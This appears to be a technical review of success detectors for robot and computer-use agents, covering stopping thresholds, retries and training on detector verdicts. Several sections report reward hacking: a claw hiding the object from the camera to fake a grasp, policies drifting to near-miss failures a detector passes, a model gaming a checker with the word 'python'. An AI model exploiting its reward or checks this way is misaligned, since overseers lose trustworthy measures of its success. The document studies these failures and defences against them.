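Speed matters more when a detector guides an agent during a task than when it judges a finished recording. With the true distance supplied in both cases, the policy succeeded in 81.4% of episodes using object descriptions from GPT-6 Astra and 78.6% using descriptions from the researchers' own small model. But Astra took at least 9.3 seconds per step, compared with one second for the small model.

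Some apparent stopping errors are mistakes in the benchmark. For example, its official scoring can count a stop at a couch as a failure because the label is "sofa". The program that generated the training demonstrations succeeded in 72% of episodes under the official scoring and 96% under the corrected scoring.

In *Dual-Layer Semantic-Spatial Belief Mapping for Aerial Object Goal Navigation* (2026), only 42.36% of a drone's deliberate stops met the success criterion. The drone could recognise the target with high confidence and still stop too far away because it misjudged the distance.

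### Finding the moment in a video

Google DeepMind has built completion checks into its Gemini Robotics-ER models, which plan a robot's steps and leave the movements to another model. *Gemini Robotics-ER 1.6* (Graesser and Xu, 2026) announces the April 2026 version and presents success detection as a way to choose between retrying a failed step and moving on to the next. The model can combine several camera views, for example to check whether a pen is in its holder.

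The July 2026 version, Gemini Robotics ER 2, detects success from video instead of still images. Hansen and Xu (2026), in *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2*, report the developer's own results on two tasks:

- In moment finding, the model identifies when a key event happens, such as a cup becoming full. Its accuracy was 91.3%, and its answers were off by an average of 0.96 seconds.
- In progress classification, the model assigns a video to one of five levels, from 0–20% complete to 80–100% complete. It was right 57.4% of the time.

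An error of about one second hardly matters when a robot is putting a pen in a holder, but if it takes five seconds to fill a cup, stopping one second late means pouring a fifth of a cup too much. The announcement doesn't state how close an answer had to be to count as correct, so the 91.3% is hard to compare with other results.

Google's developer guide, *Video understanding*, gives an example prompt for moment finding that supplies a video file and asks for the time in seconds at which the task was completed, or "null" if it never was. A model that receives the whole file can use what happens after the event, such as the robot letting go and moving away, but a robot that is pouring has to stop before that evidence is available. ER 2 can also process live video, but a score on recorded files may overestimate how well it times a stop.

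The progress result is well above the 20% expected from guessing among five equally common levels, but it is too low for progress estimates alone to determine when an agent should stop. Even a correct answer of "80–100%" could describe either a finished task or one that still lacks its last step.

### Retrying until the detector accepts

Suppose an agent succeeds in 30% of its attempts, and the detector recognises 80% of successes. The agent starts over after each attempt until the detector outputs "success". The precision formula from the first section gives the share of accepted attempts that succeeded.

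| False positive rate | Accepted attempts that are real successes | Average number of attempts |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.24 / (0.24 + 0.14) = 63% | 2.6 |
| 1% | 0.24 / (0.24 + 0.007) = 97% | 4.0 |

Even the weaker detector raises the agent's success rate from 30% to 63%. The other 37% of runs end in failures that the agent reports as successes. Lowering the false positive rate to 1% removes nearly all of these false reports but adds about one and a half attempts per task.

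These figures assume that every attempt starts from the same state and has the same chance of success. That is reasonable in a simulator, but a physical robot may have knocked the object off the table on an earlier attempt, and the agent can't do some tasks at all. Retrying those tasks only gives the detector more chances to accept a failure.

Retrying also repeats tasks that the agent has already completed, as Pan and colleagues noticed on web tasks. In the example, each attempt has a 6% chance of succeeding but being rejected. The chance that this happens at least once before an attempt is accepted is 14% with the weaker detector and 20% with the stricter one, because the agent makes more attempts with the stricter one. If the task is to place an order, the stricter detector leads to a duplicate order in one run out of five. Before retrying a purchase or message, the agent should look for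 evidence of the earlier attempt.

Landeg and Tambe (2026), in *If at First You Don't Succeed, Backtrack*, give a simple formula for whether such interventions help. Let S and F be the shares of attempts that succeed and fail without any intervention. If the intervention rescues a fraction c of the failures and spoils a fraction b of the successes, the success rate changes by

cF − bS

On an easy set of tasks, one policy succeeded 124 times as often as it failed. Turning 1% of its successes into failures would therefore lose more successes than rescuing every failure would gain.

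One test used a small network that reads a VLA's internal activations and predicts whether the current attempt will fail. Although the network doesn't detect success, it raises the same problem of when to interrupt. If the predicted chance of failure is high enough, the arm retraces its recent movements and the policy tries again from there. On long simulated tasks, this raised the success rates of three policies from 61.0% to 68.4%, 85.3% to 92.4%, and 94.7% to 96.3%.

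For the strongest of the three policies, a lower threshold could turn the gain into a loss. In a test on recordings, the detector flagged 80% of failures and 2.0% of successes at a threshold of 0.99, and 96% of failures and 6.1% of successes at 0.90. Because this policy fails only about 5% of the time, slightly more than half of the flags at 0.90 would interrupt attempts that were going to succeed. At that threshold, its success rate fell by 1.9 points with long retreats but still rose by 0.8 points with short ones, so how much each false alarm disrupts an attempt matters as well as how many there are.

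*Guardian* (Pacaud, Garcia and colleagues, 2025) tested retries on a real robot arm. The detector checks the plan and then each step. If it reports a failure, the robot replans or repeats the step, up to three times. The table gives total results for three tasks: putting food in a box, arranging fruit and stacking cups. In the disturbed trials, a person moved or swapped objects while the robot was working.

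| Detector | Successes, normal trials | Successes, disturbed trials |
|---|---|---|
| None | 34 of 60 | 9 of 60 |
| InternVL3-8B, not fine-tuned | 28 of 60 | 25 of 60 |
| Guardian (InternVL3-8B, fine-tuned) | 44 of 60 | 38 of 60 |

The same untuned model seemed to hurt in normal trials and clearly helped in disturbed ones. The loss of six successes out of 60 in normal trials could be chance, but the pattern matches what the formula predicts. When the robot fails most of the time, there are many failures to correct and few successes to disrupt. Guardian helped in both conditions, but on the kind of robot where it had also beaten its base model in FailBench. In simulation, it raised the average success rate from 45% to 54%.

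A retry also requires the agent to treat the step as failed. *FEIJOA* (2026) replayed 20 failed steps by a mobile robot to the language model that controlled it. The model marked the step as done and moved on in 9 of the 20 cases when given only a status message, in 6 when given images from before and after the step, and in 2 when given a separate detector's verdict along with the images. The researchers appear to have found these failures by checking the detector's "failure" verdicts, so the sample probably leaves out failures the detector missed.

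### Teaching a computer-use agent to stop

Sahu and Pandey tried to correct an agent's behaviour by using one detector in four roles. The agent was Holo3, a 35-billion-parameter model that receives the current screenshot and a list of its recent actions. The detector was Claude Sonnet 4.6, which judged whether the task was complete, gave its evidence, and recommended a next action. They ran the agent on copies of five websites and used the sites' databases to score finished tasks.

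The detector's recommendation was added to the agent's prompt as a hint. On Fiverr, this made the agent recognise that it had already placed the order. On a copy of the job site Indeed, the agent ignored the hint, even when the hint gave the exact place to click, because it wrongly concluded that a search filter was already on.

**As a teacher and a reward**, the detector supplied the signal for further training. The agent was trained to imitate the recommended action at steps where it had done badly, and it received a reward of 1 for a step that made progress and 0 for acting after the task was complete. Sahu and Pandey then tested the Fiverr agent on 34 screenshots from eight new attempts, all taken after the order had gone through. The table gives the share of screenshots at which the agent chose "done", averaged over training runs.

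| Training | Chose "done" | Training runs |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.00 | – |
| Reward only | 0.00 | 3 |
| Teacher only | 1.00 | 3 |
| Both | 0.97 | 5 |

The reward alone had no effect because this kind of training can only strengthen actions the agent sometimes tries, and the agent never chose "done" until it learned to by imitation.

The 0.97 is weak evidence that the agents stop at the right time, because "done" was the right answer on every test screenshot and an agent that always stopped immediately would have scored 1.00. Some of the trained agents stopped too early on unfinished tasks. The result also depends on the training data. In a larger experiment, with eight training runs on each of three separate batches of attempts, the average was 0.79. The published confidence interval for the 0.97, from 0.95 to 0.99, is probably too narrow, because it counts each of the 34 screenshots five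 times, once per training run.

**As a gate**, the detector must confirm that the task is complete before the agent can stop. A gate needs far fewer checks than polling, since it runs only when the agent proposes to finish. *CANDID* (2026) includes a strict version, which rejects the proposal unless the screenshots directly show that the agent has met every requirement. A gate can prevent early stops, but it can't stop an agent that never proposes to finish. If it rejects a task that is actually complete, the agent goes back to work and may repeat an action, such as placing an order a second time.

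Sahu and Pandey give little evidence that the gate is accurate. They compared four models on 16 screenshots, only two of which showed a completed task. None of the models marked any of the 14 unfinished tasks as complete, but a detector with a 5% false positive rate would also get all 14 right about half the time. At that rate, 64% of runs would stop early under the polling assumptions. Claude recognised both completed tasks, GPT-4o and the larger Qwen model recognised one each, and the smaller Qwen model recognised neither.

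In complete runs on Fiverr, the trained agent and the original each finished the task correctly in 2 of 5 attempts. The original happened not to over-execute in any of its five runs. It failed the other three because it didn't get through the checkout, which learning to stop couldn't fix. On a copy of Shopify, the trained agent learned to click a form field it had been missing, but it still failed all five attempts because the form had other required fields.

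Training did improve task success on a copy of LinkedIn, where the agent had to send a connection request with a note. The trained agent succeeded in 8 of 20 attempts, compared with 0 of 15 for the original. It learned to type the note, which was the only thing preventing success. Sahu and Pandey added LinkedIn attempts after the first ones looked promising, so their p-value of 0.006 is somewhat too low, though a difference this large is unlikely to be due to chance alone. They also showed that an agent can learn the stopping action, but not yet that learning it leads to more completed tasks.

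## What happens when the verdict becomes the training reward?

When a detector's verdicts are used to train the policy, training reinforces whatever the detector labels a success, which may include failures. A mistake that the detector makes repeatedly can therefore change what the policy does in every later run, whereas a wrong verdict that only stops an agent too early spoils one run.

### Two ways to train on a verdict

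The simpler way to use the verdict in training is to have the policy make many attempts, then fine-tune it on the ones the detector passes. Pan and colleagues did this with individual steps on phone tasks. Successes that the detector wrongly rejects are left out of the training data, and the policy is trained to imitate any failures the detector wrongly passes.

If the policy copied the accepted attempts perfectly, its new success rate would equal the precision of the "success" verdicts. The agent from the first section succeeds 20% of the time. With a detector that gets 85% of successes and 85% of failures right, one round of filtering would raise that rate to 59%, and a second round to 89%. Real gains are much smaller because imitation is imperfect. The calculation also assumes that the detector still rejects 85% of failures after the policy has changed.

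The other way is reinforcement learning, where the verdict becomes a number, usually 1 for success and 0 for failure. In a common method called Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), the agent attempts the same task several times, and the program compares each attempt's reward with the others'. It computes A much as in VeriCUA's training, but uses the mean and standard deviation of rewards from attempts at one task instead of a batch of different tasks.

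If two of eight attempts pass, A is about 1.73 for those two and −0.58 for the other six. Training makes the actions in the passing attempts more likely and those in the rejected attempts less likely, so the policy also learns from the rejected attempts, which filtering discards.

*ZeroGUI* (Yang, Su and colleagues, 2025) compared filtering with reinforcement learning on a computer-use agent, using a VLM's verdicts for both. On a group of OSWorld tasks, the agent's success rate was 22.4% after filtering a fixed set of attempts, 24.5% after collecting and filtering new attempts as the policy improved, and 27.2% after reinforcement learning.

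### The expected reward

Let p be the policy's true success rate, t the share of successes that the detector recognises, and f its false positive rate. An attempt can earn a reward of 1 by succeeding and being recognised, which has probability tp, or by failing and passing anyway, which has probability f(1 − p). The expected reward is therefore

q = tp + f(1 − p) = f + (t − f)p

Let t be the probability that the detector accepts a successful attempt, and f the probability that it accepts a failed one. If t is greater than f and both are the same for every behaviour, a policy that succeeds more often earns more reward on average. With t = 0.9 and f = 0.05, policies that succeed 10%, 30% and 60% of the time earn an average of 0.135, 0.305 and 0.56 per attempt. The detector's errors shrink the differences between policies, so learning takes more attempts.

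Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, worked out what this means for GRPO. In their model, the average value of A is higher for successes than for failures by

(t − f) / √(q(1 − q))

If t exceeds f, the success rate rises towards 100%, and errors affect only how long that takes. If t and f are equal, the policy drifts, and if f is larger, the success rate falls towards zero. In all three cases, a policy that never succeeds can't learn, because it has no successes to reinforce. Rad and colleagues added random errors to the test results used to train a small language model to write Python, and training went from helpful to harmful at about t = f.

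The formula also helps explain why false positives can slow a weak agent more than false negatives do. Suppose an agent succeeds 10% of the time. A detector with t = 0.3 and f = 0 gives successes an advantage of 1.76 over failures. A detector with t = 1 and f = 0.7 has the same t − f but gives successes an advantage of only 0.68. These figures assume large groups, because the stricter detector would often reward nothing in a small group.

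*Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies of errors in the rewards used to train language models, reports results consistent with this. Errors also lowered the score that Rad and colleagues' model reached in a fixed amount of training. With t − f at 0.3, it scored 16.0 when most errors were false negatives and 14.6 when most were false positives, compared with 20.8 without errors.

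Some models tolerate a lot of random error in the reward. In another study from the survey, a Qwen model scored 72% after training with flipped rewards on 40% of its maths questions, compared with 76% without flips. A Llama model collapsed when 30% of the rewards were flipped, although the formula predicts only slower learning.

### When errors depend on behaviour

Success detectors tend to pass particular kinds of failure, such as a peg that stops just short of its hole, rather than making errors at random. A policy that produces more of those failures has a higher f, even with the same detector.

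| Policy | p | t | f | Expected reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, whose failures are obvious | 0.30 | 0.90 | 0.05 | 0.05 + 0.85 × 0.30 = 0.305 |
| B, whose failures are near misses | 0.10 | 0.90 | 0.40 | 0.40 + 0.50 × 0.10 = 0.45 |

Training favours B, which succeeds a third as often as A. Measuring the detector separately on each policy might not reveal the problem, because t is well above f in both rows. B gets more reward than A whenever the detector passes more than about 24% of B's near misses.

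A test before training could easily miss the problem too. Suppose 95% of the starting policy's failures are obvious and 5% are near misses, and the detector wrongly accepts 5% of the obvious failures and 40% of the near misses. Its overall false positive rate is then 0.95 × 5% + 0.05 × 40%, or just under 7%. As training makes near misses more common among the failures, that rate rises towards 40%, although the detector hasn't changed. Training itself causes this distribution shift, towards the attempts that the detector judges least accurately.

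How much a policy learns to exploit a detector's error depends on whether it can find the error and repeat it. Gupta and Joshi describe an experiment in which an arithmetic checker wrongly passed any response containing the word "python". The model being trained learned to use the word, and its accuracy fell from 85.6% to 0.6%. When a similar trigger worked only half the time, the model didn't learn to use it.

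Some false positives give the policy nothing it can learn to exploit. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) studies code training with tests that accept some wrong programs. Close to half of the reward given because of these gaps went to programs with real bugs, but the share of false positives didn't grow during training. Those errors were concentrated in particular tasks, which the policy couldn't choose to attempt more often.

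Agents can also learn to exploit human judges. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu et al., 2026) describes a 2017 experiment in which people watched pairs of short clips of a robot claw and chose the one that came closer to grasping an object. The training program inferred a reward from their choices. The people saw only one camera angle, and the claw learned to move between the camera and the object so that it looked as if it was holding the object when it wasn't. The researchers fixed this by adding visual cues that made depth easier to judge. More careful judges might not have helped, since the original view contained little evidence of depth.

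### Early evidence that false positives do more harm

Huang, Liu and colleagues (2024) tested learned rewards in *The Dark Side of Rich Rewards*, using three games where the game itself rarely gives rewards. They gave the agent written instructions and added extra reward when a VLM measured a high similarity between its behaviour and the current instruction. For comparison, they trained agents with a bonus for exploring unfamiliar situations. The table shows scores for one of their two reward models, and higher scores are better. BiMI is their proposed correction.

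| Reward | Montezuma's Revenge | Minigrid | Crafter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Game only | 0.151 | 24.9 | 16.8 |
| Game and exploration bonus | 0.174 | 55.5 | 19.7 |
| Game and VLM | 0.142 | 12.4 | 9.4 |
| Game and VLM with BiMI | 0.162 | 37.5 | 8.0 |
| Game, VLM with BiMI and exploration bonus | 0.267 | 57.7 | 11.0 |

In all three games, the agent did worse with the uncorrected VLM reward than with no extra reward. In Montezuma's Revenge, the agent received rewards for falling off cliffs. The similarity score also stayed high when Huang and colleagues played a recording backwards or put "do not" in front of the instruction.

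To compare false negatives with false positives, Huang and colleagues replaced the VLM with a perfect reward and added one kind of error at a time. One version withheld some of the rewards for reaching subgoals. The other rewarded every subgoal but also gave a small one-off reward at some other locations on the map. The false rewards did more harm than the missing ones. The comparison isn't quite even, because removing a tenth of the subgoal rewards and adding rewards to a tenth of the map are different amounts of error. Huang and colleagues also warn that their very sparse rewards may exaggerate the harm from false positives. In easier tasks, some reward for partial progress might help the agent explore.

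BiMI gives a fixed reward once, when the similarity exceeds a high threshold, and subtracts a penalty if the VLM has recently been passing that instruction often. It helped in two of the games but lowered the score in Crafter. Combined with the exploration bonus, it clearly beat the bonus alone only in Montezuma's Revenge. One weakness is that the penalty applies even when an instruction passes often because the agent has become good at it, rather than because the detector is lenient.

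### Predicted reward without success

In *From Demonstrations to Rewards*, Gumbsch, Barcellona and colleagues (2026) found a more extreme case with a current VLM. They trained a simulated robot arm to put a nut on a peg, using the open model Qwen3-VL to judge success after every step. The predicted reward rose during training, but the policy never completed the task. The VLM often labelled the attempt a success while the robot was still picking up the nut.

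Gumbsch and colleagues call this reward hacking, but the error rates they report suggest that the detector was also unusable for this task from the start. On clips from expert demonstrations, it labelled 0.6% of the successful states and 5.3% of the unfinished ones as successes. Because it passes unfinished states more often than successful ones, the expected reward falls as the true success rate rises, even if the error rates are the same for every behaviour.

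Their remedy, Demo2Reward, rewrites the detector's instruction before training and leaves the model itself unchanged:

1. A person or a scripted controller provides a few demonstrations, three per task in the simulated experiments. Every frame has a label for whether the task is complete.
2. The program cuts each demonstration into clips that all start at the beginning and end at successive frames. The early clips supply the negative examples.
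3. A second VLM reads the current instruction, its error rates, a demonstration and some misjudged clips, then proposes a new instruction.
4. The detector judges the clips with the new instruction, and the program keeps it if the score improves.

The score is

(1 − f) + 0.01t

so reducing false positives by one point is worth as much as recognising 100 points more successes. This nearly rewards a detector that always answers "failure", which scores 1.00 when a perfect one scores 1.01. To avoid getting stuck there, Gumbsch and colleagues ran 100 rounds of rewriting from ten different starts and kept the best result. The table gives percentages on the demonstration clips.

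| Task | t before | f before | t after | f after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pick and place a can | 100 | 26.1 | 68.8 | 0 |
| Put a nut on a peg | 0.6 | 5.3 | 14.9 | 0 |
| Pull a box with a stick | 0 | 0 | 41.3 | 0 |
| Fit a square nut | 33.3 | 1.4 | 6.7 | 0 |

In the last row, rewriting the instruction cut t − f from 0.32 to 0.07. The policy trained with the new instruction did better, whereas the expected-reward formula with fixed error rates predicts slower learning. A likely reason for the mismatch is that the clips come from demonstrations that all end in success, so they show unfinished attempts but not the mistakes a learning policy makes. A detector that passes 1.4% of these clips may pass far more of the policy's own failures.

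Some of the new instructions describe the task more precisely, for example by requiring that the nut rest fully on the peg with no visible gap. Others fit the demonstrations rather than the task. One version of the box-closing instruction requires that the box be visibly lifted off the table, and another calls a blue stick red, apparently because the VLM misidentified the color. Such instructions could fail if the camera or the scene changed.

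In simulation, Demo2Reward raised success rates, as measured by the simulator, by up to 40% over the original instruction. On one task, pushing a mug under a coffee machine, it did nearly as well as training on the true result. RoboReward and most of the other learned rewards achieved almost nothing on these tasks. On a real arm putting a lid on a pot, the policy succeeded about as often as one trained on a hand-written check. After around 100 attempts, its success rate was about 20% higher than with the original instruction. The hand-written check tested only whether the gripper holding the lid was within a few centimetres of a target position, and each reward had only three training runs.

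Larger models can have the same problem. *SOLE-R1* (2026) reports that when GPT-5 or Gemini supplied the reward for robot training, most failed runs had high predicted success but low true success. With the paper's own specialised reward model, failures more often came from rewards that were too flat or noisy for the policy to learn from.

### When success and failure rise together

The true success rate can also rise while the policy learns something wrong. In *CriticHack*, Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026) trained a simulated robot to open the middle drawer of a cabinet. Before training, it succeeded in 17.2% of attempts and opened the upper drawer instead in 14.1%. The table shows the changes in percentage points.

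| Training reward | Success | Wrong drawer |
|---|---|---|
| Robometer | +10.2 | +10.9 |
| RoboReward | +5.9 | +11.6 |
| True result from the simulator | +13.9 | +1.6 |

Someone who monitored only the success rate would conclude that Robometer was working. The same policies behaved similarly on a real arm, in 120 trials for each reward. Wrong-drawer failures rose from 8.3% to 24.2% when the training reward came from Robometer, and only to 10.0% when it came from the true result.

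Robometer also looked good in a conventional accuracy test, separating successes from failures with an AUC of 0.85 on the starting policy's attempts. But when the only failures counted were those where the robot opened the wrong drawer, the AUC was 0.54, close to guessing. In most failures the robot never opened a drawer, so the overall AUC mostly reflected these easy cases.

Luo and colleagues explain which outcomes training will increase. Reinforcement learning often includes a penalty, of strength β, for moving away from the starting policy. When the penalty is strong, the frequency P(c) of an outcome c changes according to

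d log P(c) / d(1/β) = E[r | c] − E[r]

where E[r | c] is the average reward for that outcome and E[r] the average over all attempts. An outcome becomes more common if it earns more than the average of the attempts it can replace. It doesn't have to earn more than success. Here, Robometer's average score was 0.64 for successes, 0.61 for wrong-drawer failures and 0.32 overall, which implies about 0.18 for the remaining failures. Training therefore replaced those low-scoring failures with both of the other outcomes.

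Since this rule needs only the starting policy's attempts, it can predict problems before training. In a second task, the robot had to stack a red cube on a block and ignore a similar cube beside it. The starting policy chose a cube mostly by position, and Robometer gave higher scores to stacks made from one of the two positions. When the wrong cube was in that position, wrong stacks rose from 20% to 69%. In two other arrangements, wrong stacks disappeared and success rose above 80%. The rule was right in all nine sets of training runs, and the researchers had made seven of the predictions in advance. All nine sets used one of these two tasks, so the rule still needs testing on others.

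### Where training on verdicts has worked

The most impressive robot results come from detectors that have to recognise only one task. In *Precise and Dexterous Robotic Manipulation via Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning* (2024), Luo, Xu and colleagues trained real robots to assemble a timing belt, fit parts to a computer motherboard and whip a block out of a Jenga tower. Their system, HIL-SERL, uses a separate image classifier for each task, which gives a reward of 1 on completion and 0 otherwise. On almost all the tasks, policies reached near-perfect success rates after 1 to 2.5 hours of training. On average, they succeeded about twice as often as policies that learned by imitation from the same amount of human data.

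Other parts of the setup also contribute to these results. The policy starts with 20 to 30 demonstrations, and a person can correct it during training by taking control of the arm. These interventions probably make the classifier harder to exploit, because the person can interrupt a strange strategy before the policy repeats it many times. The cameras and objects also stay the same, so the classifier faces much less distribution shift than a general detector. *Dexterous Grasping with Real-World Robotic Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses the same kind of classifier for a robotic hand.

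Another approach is to keep a true reward and add a learned one. *VLA-RL* (Lu, Guo and colleagues, 2025) did this in a simulator that reports whether each task succeeded. Its learned reward model estimates progress during the attempt. To create the model's training labels, a program divides recordings of successful attempts wherever the gripper opens or closes, and marks moments when the arm almost stops as progress. On one set of tasks, the policy succeeded 85.8% of the time with the true reward alone and 90.2% with both. Across 40 tasks, the full method raised the starting policy's success rate from 76.5% to 81.0%. This is evidence that a learned reward can speed up training when a true one is also available, but it doesn't show that a verdict can replace the true reward.

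Computer-use agents have improved without any true reward during training. The agent in *DigiRL* (2024) learned to do tasks on emulated Android phones with rewards from a VLM evaluator, which disagreed with people on 2.8% of attempts on average. It succeeded on 67.2% of tasks, compared with 38.5% for the best earlier agent. Because those are different agents, the gain of just over 9% over filtered imitation is more informative about the training method.

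ZeroGUI gives a clearer test, because OSWorld's scripts measured the result but were not used for the training reward. GPT-4o wrote the practice tasks, and an open VLM judged the attempts. The agent UI-TARS improved from 17.7% to 20.2% on all the OSWorld tasks, and a weaker agent improved from 3.0% to 4.9%. UI-TARS's 20.2% includes the effect of practising on the test tasks, where the VLM, not the scripts, judged its attempts. Without that practice it reached 18.2%, a gain too small to distinguish from the variation between test runs.

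After training, UI-TARS was also worse at reporting that a task was impossible, which is the correct response in 30 of OSWorld's 369 tasks. The published success rates imply that it did so in about 90% of those tasks before training and 70% afterwards. Yang and colleagues suggest that false positives made the agent overconfident, or that the VLM didn't know the software well enough to recognise an impossible request. The overall score doesn't show this loss because success on the feasible tasks rose from 11.3% to 15.8%.

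They also trained agents with different versions of the detector and compared each version with human labels. The voting version gave a reward only if the VLM answered "success" every time it was asked.

| Detector's input | Precision | Successes recognised | Agent's success rate after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| All screenshots | 53.7% | 61.7% | 25.6% |
| All screenshots and the agent's responses | 44.3% | 74.5% | 24.0% |
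| All screenshots, with voting | 61.5% | 51.1% | 27.2% |

The most precise detector trained the best agent, even though it missed almost half of the successes. If 20% of the labelled attempts had succeeded, t − f would be 0.48, 0.51 and 0.43, with the highest value for the detector that trained the worst agent. Dividing by √(q(1 − q)), as in Rad and colleagues' formula, would give 1.15, 1.08 and 1.16, which ranks the detectors in the same order as the agents they trained. The differences between the agents are small, though, and repeated training runs might change their order.

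Training on verdicts from the later detectors VeriCUA and VAGEN also improved agents. Both can inspect the machine, so an agent has fewer ways to pass by only appearing to succeed.

### Making the reward harder to exploit

Negative examples added to the detector's training data help most when they resemble failures that the policy can produce and the detector would otherwise mark as successes. More recordings of robots missing the drawer completely would improve overall accuracy but would not stop a robot from opening the wrong drawer. Luo and colleagues recommend including examples of the right action on the wrong object. Developers of HIL-SERL classifiers can likewise collect extra examples of the mistakes they notice. In the two-policy example, the added negatives would have to bring the false positive rate on near misses below 24% before training would favor policy A.

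Developers can't collect examples of a trick the policy hasn't discovered yet, so the detector may need retraining while the policy learns. The best evidence comes from language models. Gupta and Joshi describe a judge that some policies learned to satisfy with empty answers. Fine-tuning the judge on inputs that had fooled it cut the average number of false positives per training run from 655 to 42 and prevented all eight of the collapses seen with the original judge. But one round of retraining isn't a permanent fix, since a new search still found inputs that passed 9% to 31% of the time.

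Retraining the detector needs fresh labels, which take a lot of work to collect on a robot. Reviewing only the attempts that the detector passed would save time, since every false positive is among them. If a person checks 200 such attempts and finds 20 failures, precision is 90%, plus or minus about four percentage points. Repeating this check during training would show whether precision is falling as the policy changes. Measuring false negatives would also require a sample of rejected attempts.

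Penalising false positives takes less work, because it often needs only a stricter instruction, a higher threshold or several agreeing verdicts. The main drawback is that many successes go unrewarded. If an agent succeeds 20% of the time and a detector with no false positives recognises 7% of its successes, only 1.4% of attempts receive a reward. Even a group of 64 attempts, the size used in ZeroGUI, would contain no reward about 40% of the time, and such a group gives GRPO no training signal. A strict detector is also still vulnerable if it accepts one kind of failure. Luo and colleagues found that gentler training only slowed the growth of wrong-drawer failures.

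In simulation, developers can sometimes remove the misleading evidence. Luo and colleagues took the final state of each attempt, moved every object the instruction didn't name back to its starting position, and rendered new images for Robometer to score. The new images showed the upper drawer in its starting position, so pulling it further open no longer looked like progress. Wrong-drawer failures now scored 0.19 on average, below the overall average of 0.27, so the rule no longer predicted that they would increase. With this reward, success on the drawer task rose by 14.1 points and wrong-drawer failures by only 1.9, about the same as with the true result. On the stacking task, success rose from 19% to 82% and wrong stacks disappeared. The method needs a simulator that can move objects individually, but the resulting policies also opened the wrong drawer less often on the real robot.

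Occasionally using a trustworthy check can help where such a repair is impossible. In one of the language-model experiments that Gupta and Joshi describe, using a true reward at every tenth training step was enough to get past a plateau caused by false positives. Preventing a complete collapse required a true reward at every second step, and even then the model kept using the trick.

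## Should stopping, reward and evaluation use the same detector and threshold?

Stopping an agent, rewarding it and measuring how often it succeeds should use different thresholds, because the same detector error does a different amount of harm in each use. Sharing one detector across all three saves money, but it completely hides some of the detector's errors.

### Deriving a threshold from the costs

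Suppose a detector gives an attempt a probability s of having succeeded. Accepting a failure costs C_fp, rejecting a success costs C_fn, and correct verdicts cost nothing. The expected costs are:

- Accept: (1 − s) × C_fp
- Reject: s × C_fn

Accepting is cheaper when the first is smaller than the second, which rearranges to

s > C_fp / (C_fp + C_fn)

If a false acceptance is nine times as bad as a false rejection, the threshold is 0.9. Counting a false rejection as a loss of 1, when the probability of success s is 0.8, accepting gives an average loss of 1.8 and rejecting gives 0.8.

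The threshold can be low for a reversible robot step. Suppose a robot has to grasp a cup before moving it. If the program wrongly accepts the grasp, the robot moves an empty gripper and loses 5 seconds before it detects the error. If the program wrongly rejects the grasp, the robot puts the cup down and spends 15 seconds trying again. The program minimizes the expected delay by accepting the grasp when the estimated probability of success is above 5/(5 + 15), or 0.25.

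An agent that makes payments needs one threshold before it pays and another after. Before the agent pays, the detector checks whether the right item is in the cart. If a wrong purchase costs the user $60 and an unnecessary request for confirmation costs 60 cents of their time, the threshold is about 0.99. After the agent pays, the detector checks whether the order went through. Wrongly concluding that it did might cost $6 in delay, while wrongly concluding that it didn't leads to a second $60 order, so the threshold falls to 6/66, or about 0.09.

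An agent that can open the order page can also check whether the order went through. If the check costs 60 cents and is conclusive, the agent should check when the estimated probability that the order went through is between 0.01 and 0.9. Above that range it should accept without checking, and below it, it should reorder without checking.

The harm from errors in a training reward is harder to quantify. A false rejection usually wastes one good example. The harm from a false acceptance depends on whether the policy can learn to repeat the failure, and it may grow during training. The formula also covers only one decision at a time, so it doesn't directly give a threshold for polling, where the risk of a false stop builds up over many checks.

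### Why the probabilities must be calibrated

The cost formula works only if the detector is calibrated, meaning that a fraction s of the attempts it scores s are successes. Suppose only 70% of the attempts it scores 0.9 are successes, a false acceptance costs 9, and a false rejection costs 1. Accepting one of these attempts then costs 2.7 on average, while rejecting it costs 0.7.

A detector calibrated on one agent can be miscalibrated on another, even if it recognises successes and failures equally well on both. Suppose an engineer calibrated a detector on attempts of which half succeeded. A score of 0.9 then means odds of 9 to 1 in favour of success. For an agent that succeeds 10% of the time, the odds before looking at the recording are 1 to 9 instead of 1 to 1. The same score then means odds of 1 to 1, or a 50% probability of success.

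Changing the robot or camera can also make the probabilities less reliable, so users need some labelled attempts by their own agent before they apply a cost-based threshold.

### A stricter threshold for training data

*VLAW* (Guo, Lee and colleagues, 2026) uses a strict threshold to select training examples for a robot arm. A world model generates video of the policy's attempts, and a fine-tuned Qwen3-VL with 4 billion parameters classifies whether each attempt succeeded from 16 frames. An attempt counts as a success only if the probability of "yes" exceeds 0.8, and the policy is then trained to imitate the successes.

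They chose this rule because the model's direct yes-or-no answers marked too many failures as successes. The table compares the two rules on 40 attempts they labelled by hand.

| Rule | Successes accepted | Successes rejected | Failures accepted | Failures rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct yes or no | 15 | 7 | 8 | 10 |
| Probability of "yes" above 0.8 | 10 | 12 | 2 | 16 |

The stricter rule raises precision from 65% to 83%, but it also rejects more than half of the successes. Total errors fall only from 15 to 14. The stricter rule accepted only 12 attempts, so its true precision could be anywhere from about 55% to 95%.

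Discarding successes is acceptable here because the world model generates 500 attempts per task in each round, compared with 50 on the real robot. After two rounds, the policy's average success rate on five kinds of real task rose from 46.0% to 86.8%. Imitating only the successful real attempts gave 75.2%. Guo and colleagues don't report training a policy with the direct answers, so we don't know how much the threshold contributed to this gain.

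The same threshold would work badly for stopping and evaluation. A robot that retried after every rejection would repeat 12 of the 22 tasks it had completed. In evaluation, the strict rule would give a success rate of 30%, when the true rate is 55%. The direct answers give 57.5%, which is close to the true rate only because the 8 false acceptances and 7 false rejections nearly cancel. With the same error rates, an agent that succeeded 10% of the time would get an estimated success rate of 47%.

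### One detector at every stage

Using different thresholds for stopping, reward and evaluation doesn't solve the problem of circularity, because all three still share the detector's errors. Suppose a robot has learned to leave a peg just short of its hole, at an angle where the detector's score clears all three thresholds. Out of 100 attempts, 30 insert the peg, 50 stop short and 20 fail visibly. If the detector judges the other attempts correctly, the average reward is 0.8, the stopping check accepts the 50 near misses, and the evaluation reports a success rate of 80% instead of 30%.

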